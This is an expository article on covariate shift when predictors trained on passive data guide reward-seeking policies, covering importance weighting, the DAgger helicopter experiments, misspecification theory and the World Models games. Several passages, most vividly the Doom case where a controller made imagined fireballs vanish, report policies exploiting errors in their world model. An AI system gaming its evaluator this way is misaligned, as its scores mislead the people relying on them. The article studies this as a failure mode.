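# When a predictor trained on passive data serves a reward-seeking policy: covariate shift in sequential learning

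## The problem: data from one policy, predictions for another

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The idea comes from statistics, where a sample may differ from the population a researcher wants to describe. Covariate shift also arises in sequential learning, the part of machine learning in which a system takes a series of actions and each action changes the situation it faces next. Engineers often record data under one policy, or way of choosing actions, fit a model that predicts what happens next, and then use that model to find a better policy. The better policy leads to different situations, so the model has to make predictions for situations where it had few or no examples.

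People use data from one policy to make predictions for another because experimenting is often expensive or dangerous, while records are plentiful. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. A half-trained system can't be allowed to treat patients, but hospitals hold histories of treatments that physicians chose. *RENEW* (2026) still describes much the same problem: the policy may need states and actions that the fixed dataset covers poorly, and the model is unreliable there.

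### States, policies and predictors

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints. An action is what the system does in that state. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The system's goal is to make the total reward large. A policy is the rule for choosing actions; it gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state $s$. Running a policy produces a trajectory, or rollout, which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards.

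If $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $d_0$ the distribution of starting states, then a policy produces a given trajectory with probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The policy appears in this product at every step. Changing the policy therefore changes the visitation distribution, which is how often each state-action pair occurs, even though $T$ stays the same.

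Here, a predictor is any learned model that uses what has happened so far to predict next observations, rewards or values (the total reward expected from some point on). A world model is a predictor that stands in for the real environment by predicting the next state or observation from the current one and an action. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the policy maximises reward over states generated by the world model, called imagined rollouts, without interacting with the real environment.

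The behaviour policy is the policy that chose the actions when the training data were recorded. Data are passive if the learner had no control over that policy, which may have been random or fixed. A reward-seeking policy is still being trained to get higher reward, so its choices keep changing.

Covariate shift differs from a change in the environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small grid world in which obstacles stand still during training and later move one cell at every step. The same action in the same cell then has a different result, so a predictor that was perfect before the change is wrong after it. Under covariate shift such a predictor would stay perfect, because the problem comes from existing errors on inputs that were rare in the training data.

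### A ten-step walk

A walker starts at position 0 and takes ten steps, each left or right. The behaviour policy chooses each step by tossing a fair coin. The walker finishes at +10 only if all ten steps go right, which has probability $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1{,}024$. An engineer who records 1,000 episodes of this policy can expect about one arrival at +10 and has a 38% chance of recording none.

Now suppose there is a door at +10 that sometimes opens, and a second policy is trained to reach it. That policy goes right ten times and arrives in every episode. Suppose also that the predictor is right everywhere except at the door, where it is wrong half the time. The door behaves the same way under both policies, but the error affects $0.5 \times 1/1{,}024$, or about 0.05%, of random episodes and 50% of goal-seeking ones.

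The two figures differ by a factor of 1,024 because the goal-seeking policy takes the last step to the door 1,024 times as often as the random one. The coverage ratio is the largest such ratio of frequencies over all state-action pairs. It limits how much the average error can grow when the policy changes (the helicopter case gives the formal bound), and the error in the walk reaches that limit exactly.

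Testing on fresh data of the same kind would not help much. A second batch of 1,000 random episodes also has a 38% chance of containing no arrival, and the measured error would then be zero.

### When the shift does no harm

Covariate shift is sometimes harmless. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that if the class of models being fitted contains the true relation, ordinary maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the recorded outcomes most probable) is optimal in the limit of large samples, with no correction for the shift. *Lecture 3*, a set of slides by Tian (2024), gives a short explanation. For any single input $x$, the true parameter $\theta^*$ has an expected log-likelihood at least as high as any other $\theta$. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions,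 which is never negative. The average gap is therefore never negative either, however the inputs are distributed, so $\theta^*$ is a best choice for both the random policy and the goal-seeking one.

That argument assumes unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended it to finite samples. With $n$ examples, the excess error on the new inputs shrinks in proportion to

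$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data pin down the parameters, under the training inputs and the new inputs. Up to a constant factor, no other method does better. The result needs no limit on how much more often the new inputs occur.

The walk makes the formula concrete. Suppose the payoff at the end equals the walker's final position plus some noise, and the engineer fits a straight line through zero. The trace is then the mean squared final position under the goal-seeking policy, 100, divided by the same quantity under the random policy, 10. The shift costs a factor of ten, which is modest, because walks that end at +2 or −4 also carry information about the slope. If the engineer instead fits a table with a separate number for every final position, nothing carries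 over from one entry to another and the factor is 1,024. With 1,000 episodes the table may have no data at all for +10. (The theorem only applies above a minimum sample size, and an empty entry falls well short of it.)

So how strict the "enough data everywhere" condition is depends on the model. A rigid model can do without examples near the goal if its functional form is correct.

More data won't fix a predictor whose form can't match the true payoff. Suppose the payoff equals the walker's final position, except at +10, where the walker falls into a pit and receives −10. No straight line matches this payoff everywhere, a problem statisticians call misspecification. With unlimited random episodes, the best line through zero has a slope of about 0.98, so it predicts a payoff of 9.8 at +10. A policy that maximizes the predicted payoff therefore heads for the pit. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and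 colleagues (2023) proved in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that kernel ridge regression, a more flexible family of methods, behaves the same way. If the true function lies outside the class of functions the method can fit, the fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which can be a poor one for the new inputs.

Both papers suggest that very large models suffer less from misspecification because they can represent nearly anything. That seems right, but a network that can represent the pit still needs examples of it to learn from. As models become more flexible, their prediction errors therefore depend less on the form of the model and more on what the data cover.

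If some variables are hidden, the harm returns even with a flexible model and unlimited data. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a visitor to a forest who meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability and can hug it or run. Hugging the teddy pays 1, hugging the grizzly pays −0.5 and running pays 0. Hugging regardless of which bear it is therefore pays $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ on average.

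Suppose the behaviour policy could see the bear and mostly hugged teddies, while the predictor gets only the actions and rewards. Nearly every recorded hug went well, so the predictor learns a value close to 1 for hugging. If staying at home gives a reward of 0.6, a planner using this predictor goes to the forest, where even a visitor who looks before hugging gets an average reward of only 0.5.

Given the predictor's inputs, the relation between action and reward depends on which policy chose the actions, so this is no longer strictly covariate shift. Rezende and colleagues point out that a behaviour policy that ignores the bear, such as a random one, would remove the bias. They add that in complex environments a random policy needs an enormous amount of data before it reaches the interesting states, which is the same problem as in the ten-step walk.

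### Importance weighting and its limits

The classical remedy for a misspecified model is importance weighting. The engineer multiplies the error on each training example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

the ratio between how often the input occurs under the new distribution and how often it occurs in training. Inputs that the new policy favours count for more, and the weighted average error becomes an unbiased estimate of the error under the new policy. Shimodaira showed that for a misspecified model this ratio is the best weight in the limit of large samples. In the walk with the pit, an episode that ends at +10 gets weight 1,024 and every other episode gets weight 0. Given at least one arrival, the weighted line passes through −10 at +10, as it should.

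The "given" carries a lot here. Among 1,000 random episodes the whole fit rests on about one, and in 38% of such batches on none. Longer walks are much worse, because the weight of a trajectory is the product of the ratios at each step:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{behaviour}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Each step to the right multiplies the weight by 2, so twenty such steps give a weight of more than a million. Levine and colleagues review several ways to reduce the variance, such as dividing the weights by their sum or leaving out, for each reward, the weights of later steps, but conclude that the variance is still too high in many practical problems.

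The same happens with continuous actions. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) analyses importance weights between two normal distributions and finds that the weights have a fat tail whenever the new distribution has a larger variance than the one that produced the data. By its formula, the weights have infinite variance once the new distribution's variance is at least double the old one's.

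Weighting cannot correct for states that the behaviour policy could never reach. It requires every region the new policy visits to have had some chance of appearing in the training data. If the recorded walker always turned back at +5, the ratio at +10 would have a zero in the denominator, and there would be no recorded outcome there to weight.

Importance weights also fit only one target policy. A reward-seeking policy changes throughout training, so the engineer would have to keep recomputing the weights and refitting the predictor. In deep networks, the weights may also have very little effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves that, once a classifier can separate its training examples, the effect of the weights becomes negligible after enough training. The proof covers only classification of separable data, and Gogolashvili and colleagues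 still expect weighting to help where a flexible model is misspecified.

### Why a good test score is weak evidence

The usual check on a predictor is its error on held-out data, which are recorded in the same way as the training data but not used for fitting. When the predictor will guide a new policy, the relevant error is the on-policy error, measured on trajectories that policy produces. In the walk, the held-out error was 0.05% and the on-policy error was 50%.

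Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used simulations to study how a model's predictive accuracy relates to the reward earned by using it. They trained 1,000 world models for cartpole, where a moving cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 for half cheetah, a simulated running robot. They compared the probability each model assigned to the transitions in a dataset with the reward a planner earned using that model. On expert trajectories, better predictions tended to go with higher reward, though with a lot of scatter. On data spread over the whole state space, they found no clear trend. A model's average accuracy over the whole state space seems to have little to do with its accuracy in the states the planner visits.

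They also used an evolutionary search to alter a cartpole model so that its planner would earn less reward. The search changed only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, and heavily penalized any loss of likelihood on validation data. Reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that a model can fit validation data well and still lead to poor planning, but because the search was deliberate, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models. The result is still striking because the validation data came from the policy's own earlier runs rather than a random policy's.

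The mismatch can also be harmless. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) observes that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model errs, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of a bad one. A planner needs the model to rank policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this criterion precise by counting as model exploitation any pair of policies whose order under the world model is the reverse of their true order. In the walk with the pit, the fitted line ranks "always go right" first, but it is actually joint last.

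Long episodes widen the gap. Levine and colleagues restate a theorem about policies that copy an expert's actions and err at a rate $\epsilon$ on the states in the training data. Over $H$ steps, the number of mistakes can grow as $H^2\epsilon$, but it grows only as $H\epsilon$ if the policy has the same error rate on the states it reaches itself. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, these formulas give 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, leaving constants aside. The difference arises because a mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the measured error rate no longer applies, and the policy may stay in unfamiliar states until the episode ends. The theorem covers only imitation, but a policy guided by a faulty predictor can drift away from the training data in the same way.

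The direct test is to run the new policy in the real environment and measure the predictor's error there. Chen and colleagues ran this test in simulation and found much larger errors for agents trained on another agent's records than for the agent that had gathered them. In a hospital or on a road, the test requires the experiment that the recorded data were supposed to replace.

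## A simulated helicopter: one batch of data against repeated collection

When a controller (control engineering's word for a policy) works on the model but not on the machine, engineers usually collect more data. They run the controller, add the new recordings to the old ones, refit the model and try again. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, formalised this practice as an algorithm, proved a guarantee for it and used a simulated helicopter to compare it with collecting data only once. System identification means fitting a model to a machine's recorded behaviour, and "agnostic" means that the guarantee doesn't assume that any of the available models is right.

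### The practice and the older theory

In *Learning tasks from a single demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had a robot arm learn to swing up a pendulum after one human demonstration. The robot learned the goal from the demonstration but learned its model of the task from its own repeated attempts. *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), a companion paper, reports that copying the demonstrated movements was not enough to perform the task.

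Abbeel and Ng (*Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, 2005) proved that a loop of this kind works under certain conditions. A teacher, such as a human pilot, first demonstrates the task. The engineer then fits a model to all the data so far, computes a near-optimal policy for that model, and runs the policy on the real system. If it does about as well as the teacher, the engineer stops. Otherwise, the engineer adds the new trajectories to the data and refits the model.

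This loop has no step devoted to exploration. Earlier algorithms with guarantees deliberately steered the system towards states that the model predicted badly, which is risky with a helicopter. Abbeel and Ng's first crash happened during manual exploration, when a human pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

Their proof supposes that the model predicts the teacher's performance correctly. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it chose must perform at least as well in the model. If that policy does clearly worse in reality, the model must be wrong about states the policy visits, and the failed run has recorded data from those states. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate everywhere it needs to be. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and systems whose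 next state is a linear function of known features plus noise, and in both cases the class of models contains the true system.

Persistent excitation, an older method from control engineering, drives the system with inputs varied enough to cover the state-action space or, in a linear system, to excite every mode of its motion. With enough such data, the fit converges to the correct model, which is correct for any policy. Ross and Bagnell object that this too assumes the model class contains the true system. A linear model of a helicopter is only an approximation, and the best-fitting one depends on the distribution of states and actions in the data.

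### What one batch can guarantee

Ross and Bagnell start with the simplest procedure, which they call Batch. The engineer samples state-action pairs from an exploration distribution $\nu$, for example by watching an expert, and records what happens next. The engineer then fits a model $\hat T$ and computes a policy $\hat\pi$ that does well in that model. They use costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 per step.

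The model's error on a single state-action pair, $e(s,a)$, is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the true and predicted probabilities. The average of $e$ over the training data is the prediction error, $\epsilon_{\text{prd}} = \mathbb{E}_\nu[e]$.

The on-policy error of a policy $\pi$ is the average of $e$ over its visitation distribution $D_\pi$. The coverage ratio

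$$c_\nu^\pi = \sup_{s,a} \frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

links the two. Since $D_\pi(s,a)$ is never more than $c_\nu^\pi\,\nu(s,a)$, and errors are never negative, $\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\le c_\nu^\pi\,\epsilon_{\text{prd}}$.

Prediction errors then turn into errors about total cost. If single-step costs span a range $C_{\text{rng}}$, a policy's total cost in the model differs from its real total cost by at most

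$$\frac{B}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e], \qquad B=\frac{\gamma\, C_{\text{rng}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a wrong next state can change all later costs, and the other because the model can make an error at every step.

This inequality applies twice. The learned policy may cost more in reality than in the model, and a better policy $\pi'$ may look more expensive in the model than it is. Adding the two gives Ross and Bagnell's batch bound, which holds for any comparison policy $\pi'$:

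$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{oc}} + \frac{c_\nu^{\hat\pi}+c_\nu^{\pi'}}{2}\,B\,\epsilon_{\text{prd}}.$$

The term $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ (for "optimal control") is the amount by which $\pi'$ outperforms $\hat\pi$ inside the model. With a perfect planner it is at most zero. The last term accounts for the model's errors. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, meaning that its two sides are equal in some examples.

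With a discount of 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, $B = 0.9/0.1^2 = 90$. If the prediction error is 0.001, the comparison policy's ratio is 2 and the learned policy's ratio is 1,024, as in the ten-step walk, then the last term is $\tfrac12(1{,}024+2)\times 90\times 0.001 \approx 46$. The largest possible total cost is $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so the bound gives no guarantee.

The ratio of the comparison policy is unavoidable, because no method can promise to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. The ratio of the learned policy, by contrast, is unknown when the engineer chooses $\nu$, because that policy comes from a model learned from the data. In advance, the engineer can only take the largest ratio over every policy the planner might return.

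This worst case is also quite likely, because the model can badly underestimate costs in states that $\nu$ rarely samples, and the planner then picks a policy that visits those states.

The safest choice for Batch is therefore often to sample all state-action pairs equally. With 10,000 pairs, no policy's ratio can exceed 10,000, but the resulting guarantee is still very weak. Uniform sampling also usually requires being able to put the system into any state, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with most real machines. If the engineer can only run an existing policy from its usual starting states, the ratio for the learned policy can be infinite, and the learned policy can perform arbitrarily worse than the existing one.

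A larger batch reduces only part of the prediction error. Ross and Bagnell split this error into a part due to limited data, which typically shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, and a modelling error, which is the lowest error any model in the class can reach on $\nu$. The modelling error doesn't shrink with more data, and the ratios multiply it too.

### Collecting half the data with the current policy

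The iterative method extends DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an imitation learning algorithm that Ross and two colleagues had published a year earlier.

1. Start with a guess at the model and compute a good policy for it.
2. Toss a fair coin for each new sample. On heads, draw a state-action pair from the exploration distribution $\nu$ and record the next state. On tails, run the current policy in the real system from a normal start, stop with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, and keep the last transition.
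3. Add the samples to the pool of everything collected so far.
4. Refit the model on the whole pool, compute a new policy for it and return to step 2.

Stopping each run at random makes the kept transition a sample from the policy's discounted visitation distribution. This method is inefficient because, with a discount of 0.9, a run lasts ten steps on average and yields only one sample.

The guarantee covers the best policy found over all the iterations. It also covers a mixed policy, which picks one of them at random before each trajectory and follows it to the end. For either one,

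$$J \;\le\; J(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{\text{oc}} + c_\nu^{\pi'}\,B\,\bar\epsilon_{\text{prd}},$$

where the bars denote averages over iterations. The learned policy's ratio has gone. With the same numbers as before, the error term is $2\times 90\times 0.001 = 0.18$.

The proof needs the model's average error on the current policy's states and on those of $\pi'$. The coin toss lets the engineer sample the current policy's states directly, so the error on those states no longer needs a ratio. The proof still needs the ratio for $\pi'$ to convert errors on $\nu$ into errors on the states that $\pi'$ visits.

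The 250-fold gap between the batch bound of 46 and the iterative bound of 0.18 does not measure how much better the iterative method is, because the two prediction errors of 0.001 are averages over different distributions. The batch bound uses the error on $\nu$ alone, and the iterative bound uses the error on a half-and-half mix of $\nu$ and the current policy's own states. If the batch model's error on the learned policy's states is as large as its ratio allows, it is $1{,}024\times0.001$, or about 1. Its error on the mix is then about 0.5, and the iterative bound is about 92, which is just as useless as the batch bound of 46.

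So the improvement depends on whether refitting reduces the error on the mix. The iterative method makes this error visible in the data, so the engineer can work on it.

The proof must also account for the new data each policy brings, which its model has never seen. Ross and Bagnell use a result from online learning, where an algorithm must commit to a model before each new set of data arrives. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. For many common model classes, refitting on the whole pool with some regularisation is no-regret. The average prediction error $\bar\epsilon_{\text{prd}}$ then reduces to the modelling error on the pooled data plus a regret term that typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ over $N$ iterations.

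Engineers cannot compute the error $e$ from samples, because a sample shows one next state and not its probability. In practice they maximise likelihood, which amounts to minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and this bounds the prediction error through $\epsilon_{\text{prd}}\le\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_{\text{KL}}}$. A divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the error is at most 0.045, and at 0.045 the iterative term in the example rises from 0.18 to about 8 out of a possible 10. So even the better bound mostly describes how the error scales, and it will rarely certify a particular controller.

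### Hovering and flying a funnel

Ross and Bagnell ran their experiments in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has a 21-dimensional state and 4 control dimensions. One task was to hover under random forces. The other was to fly four full turns of a nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles an axis with its nose pointing at the axis.

They tried three exploration distributions:

- points along the desired trajectory, with small random changes to states and controls
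- the runs of an expert controller
- the runs of the same expert with noise added to its controls

The expert came from linearising the simulator's true dynamics around the desired trajectory, so it used information that the learners lacked. The experiment tested Batch and DAgger with each distribution, along with Abbeel and Ng's method, in which the expert supplies data only in the first iteration. Every method used the same number of samples, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds.

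For hovering, all methods fitted a linear model with 100 new transitions per iteration. The runs lasted 50 iterations without delay and 100 when the controls acted one step late. With the delay, the next state depends on information missing from the current state, so no model in the class can be correct.

DAgger clearly beat Batch in both versions with all three exploration distributions, and it reached a good policy faster. Batch did well with only one of the three distributions in each version, so an engineer who collected a single batch would have had to guess the right one.

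DAgger eventually also beat the expert. Noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from the exact hover position, and the expert's linear model was accurate only close to it. DAgger also used a linear model, but fitted it to the states the helicopter reached. This is perhaps the clearest evidence in the paper that the choice of data can matter more than the accuracy of the original equations.

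For the funnel, the methods learned a separate linear correction for each time step, with 500 samples per iteration over 100 iterations. The controller from the initial model couldn't fly the manoeuvre at all. DAgger again did well with every exploration distribution, but Batch did not.

On the hover task, Abbeel and Ng's method improved on its first policy and then plateaued, and on the funnel it improved only slightly. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert data after the first iteration. By iteration 50 of the hover task, the expert's transitions make up about 2% of the pooled data, whereas under DAgger half of the data comes from the exploration distribution.

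This dilution is harmless if the model class contains an exactly correct model. Otherwise, no model fits every region perfectly, and least squares will sacrifice accuracy on 2% of the data for a small gain on the other 98%. If the fitted model then makes the expert's way of flying look worse than it is, the planner avoids it, and no later run collects the data that would correct the mistake. When the model makes a way of flying look better than it is, the error usually gets corrected, because the policy tries it and the resulting data show the mistake.

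The experiments are limited in that they took place entirely in simulation, and the first exploration distribution requires placing the helicopter in chosen states in mid-air. During hover training, Ross and Bagnell also cut off any run that strayed too far from the hover state, because at that point someone would have had to rescue a real helicopter. Abbeel and Ng offer some reassurance from real flights, where none of the many dozens of policies they computed to fly well ever jerked the controls about as their pilot had.

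### What the guarantee leaves out

DAgger can fail if no model in the class fits the pooled data. According to Ross and Bagnell, given good planning and a suitable exploration distribution, either DAgger finds a good policy or the engineer can tell from the pooled data that a better class of models is needed. The engineer gets no such warning with Batch, because its training error can be low even when its policy flies badly.

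The condition is hard to judge in advance because the pool depends on what the policies do along the way. An erratic early policy adds states that a good policy would never visit, and the model has to fit those too. Some systems also have a simple best policy but dynamics too complex to model well. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on learning with as few assumptions as possible, cites such systems as a reason to study guarantees that don't require an accurate model of the dynamics.

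The guarantee doesn't always extend to the last policy, which is the one most people would want to use. Ross and Bagnell can cover it only if the policies' visitation distributions converge to a small region, which they don't prove. In their experiments the last policy did well. An engineer who wants the full guarantee has to either test all the policies on the real system to find the best one or accept the average performance of the mixture, which includes the early failures.

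The method also needs a near-optimal plan for every new model, which can take an enormous amount of computation. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, avoid this by improving the policy only on states drawn from the exploration distribution. They reran the helicopter task with 10 seeds and 100 samples per iteration, and their version found a better policy than the 2012 scheme from the same amount of data, with far fewer calls to the planning routine. It also did much better than a conventional planner in a maze task with sparse rewards. They attribute this partly to the policy having less opportunity to exploit model errors outside the exploration states. However, their version relies more heavily on the exploration distribution, because that distribution's coverage ratio now multiplies the planning error as well.

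They also criticize fitting the model by maximum likelihood. In one of their examples, a single early choice decides the total cost, and the engineer has two candidate models. The first is wrong only about that choice, which makes it useless, and the second is wrong about everything else. Maximum likelihood picks the useless model, and did so consistently in their experiment. That model does predict most transitions better, so more data from the current policy doesn't help.

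Vemula and colleagues instead compare the predicted and actual next states by their value under the current policy, and this favoured the useful model. The comparison requires evaluating the policy accurately inside the model, which is difficult in large problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still puts misspecification and this mismatch of objectives first among the failures of model-based methods.

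### Later theory: models that are slightly wrong everywhere

Ross and Bagnell left open whether a better method of fitting could remove the coverage ratio from the batch bound without new data. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for the simpler problem of predicting a number. They assume that some predictor in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth on every input, so its error would stay within $\varepsilon$ under any covariate shift. They ask whether the engineer can find that predictor.

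Ordinary least squares may not choose the predictor that stays accurate under a new policy. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and there are two candidates. The good predictor is off by 0.01 everywhere. The bad one is exactly right except in a region that holds 1 in 1,024 of the training inputs, where it is off by 0.32. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0001 on the training distribution, so a tiny improvement in the bad one is enough for least squares to choose it, even with unlimited data. If the new policy visits only that region, the bad predictor's mean squared error rises to about 0.1, or 1,024 times its training value.

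Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. They prove that, with a coverage ratio of $C$, the squared error of least squares can reach essentially $C\varepsilon^2$, and that it can't be larger, apart from a constant factor and the effect of limited data.

Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares every pair of candidates $f$ and $g$, but only on the inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$:

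$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\max_{g}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\left[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\right].$$

With $\tau = 3\varepsilon = 0.03$, the many inputs where the bad predictor is more accurate by 0.01 no longer count. Only the small region remains, and the good predictor is much more accurate there. The squared error under any new distribution is then at most $17\varepsilon^2$, plus a term for limited data. In the example, the first term is 0.0017 instead of 0.1.

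This shows that a single batch can contain enough information to avoid the amplification, but it doesn't yet give engineers a usable method. Amortila and colleagues say that the minimisation doesn't appear computationally tractable, and they ran no experiments on how common the problem is in practice. The term for limited data also grows in proportion to $C$, so poor coverage still increases the amount of data needed.

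Avoiding amplification also depends on the assumption that some predictor in the class is nearly right everywhere. If the engineer knows only that some predictor has a low average error on the training data, which is closer to Ross and Bagnell's modelling error, no method that picks a predictor from the class can avoid amplification in general.

Amortila and colleagues also extended the idea to reinforcement learning, using predictors of long-term value. If the recorded data cover every policy the learner might return, their method removes a factor of $\sqrt C$ (32 in the example) from the loss due to misspecification. Under a weaker condition that measures coverage only through the value predictor's errors, earlier lower bounds imply that this factor cannot be removed.

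Other recent work deals with known shifts. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) extends the analysis by Gogolashvili and colleagues from kernel ridge regression to a wider family of methods, and proves convergence rates for them under misspecification when the engineer caps very large importance weights. In an iterative scheme, an engineer could estimate these weights for the current policy. With a single batch, the engineer can't estimate them for the policy the batch will produce, because that policy is not yet known.

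Fresh data from the current policy may not be enough either when the predictor generates long sequences. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied models that produce a sequence one element at a time, including policies that imitate an expert. If the model class contains the true model, the usual training method has an error that doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. If it doesn't, the squared error can be larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to the length.

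Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the same barrier applies to every training objective that sums losses over individual steps, including those used in online imitation learning methods such as the original DAgger. A different estimator avoids the growth in principle but is impractical to compute. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better than the barrier for a simplified class of sequence models.

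In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) lists learning from a fixed dataset with a misspecified model as an open problem and says that existing results assume the model class contains the truth. The last claim is a little too strong, given the theorem by Amortila and colleagues. But Steier is right that nobody has yet combined a sharp account of model error, sample size and coverage with a practical algorithm.

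## Car racing and Doom: predictors trained on random play

The best method for the simulated helicopter repeatedly collected new data from the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, instead recorded a single batch of random play for each of two video games and trained a predictor on the images. For one of the games, they then trained a policy entirely inside the predictor. The paper contains a clear early example of model exploitation, in which a policy scores well inside a predictor by relying on its errors but does badly in reality.

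### A large predictor and a tiny controller

The system has three parts. An encoder compresses each 64 × 64 colour image into a list of numbers, 32 for the racing game and 64 for Doom. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, predicts the next list from the current list, the action and its memory. A controller computes an action from the current list and the network's memory.

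The recurrent network predicts a probability distribution instead of a single outcome, because the same situation can develop in different ways. For example, a monster may fire or hold still. The distribution is a mixture of five bell curves, each with its own weight, so different curves can represent different events.

Nearly all the parameters are in the encoder and the recurrent network. For racing, the encoder has about 4.3 million, the recurrent network about 420,000 and the controller 867. The controller is a linear formula with 288 inputs (32 numbers from the encoder and 256 from the recurrent network's memory) and three outputs for steering, acceleration and braking. Each output has 288 weights and a constant.

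Ha and Schmidhuber kept the controller small because it's hard to work out which of millions of weights contributed to a reward. Prediction doesn't have this problem, since every frame supplies a correct answer to learn from. A small controller also let them use an evolutionary search, which tests 64 controllers in 16 episodes each, then generates the next 64 with weights close to those of the best scorers.

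For each game they recorded 10,000 episodes of random actions. They trained the encoder on the images, then the recurrent network on the encoded episodes, and only then evolved the controller.

### Racing with real rewards

In the racing game, the player sees a car from above and earns points for covering a randomly generated track quickly. The game counts as solved at an average of 900 points over 100 tracks. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller averaged 906, and the best earlier score they list was 838. A controller given the encoded image but not the memory wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632. Adding a layer to that controller raised its average to 788.

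A random driver presumably takes few corners well, so there was covariate shift here too. It did little damage because the controller trained in the real game, with real rewards. The predictor's memory was only an extra input to the controller. If the predictions were poor in a fast corner, that input was less useful, but the rewards were still correct.

The racing result is therefore little evidence of how accurate the predictor was. Even a recurrent network that predicts inaccurately can retain information from earlier frames about the car's speed, which a single image lacks.

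In the conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber also report that the encoder reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the walls in Doom but missed road tiles in the racing game. The encoder had learned only to reconstruct images, with no information about which details affect the score.

### Doom without Doom

In the Doom task, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player moves left or right to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

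For this task the recurrent network also predicted whether the player would die in the next frame. If the predicted probability of death exceeded 50%, the imagined episode ended. This let Ha and Schmidhuber train the controller entirely inside the predictor. They used the real Doom only to record random play and to test finished controllers.

The imagined game was crude, and even the number of monsters was unreliable. Yet the best controller trained in it survived 1,092 steps on average in the real game.

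In the first attempts, the search had produced a controller whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some imagined episodes. When a fireball did start to form, the controller's movements made it disappear, and neither effect exists in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the predictor's memory, which is a bit like letting a player read the game engine's internal variables. In the simulated game, that memory also determines what happens next, so the search could find movements that pushed the memory into a state without fireballs. In the real game, the controller still reads the predictor's memory, but Doom's code determines whether a monster fires.

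### Adding randomness

Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, changes how the system samples from the predicted distribution. In the usual formulation, a bell curve with weight $p_k$ gets the new weight

$$p_k(\tau)=\frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}},$$

and the variance of each curve is multiplied by $\tau$. A temperature of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged.

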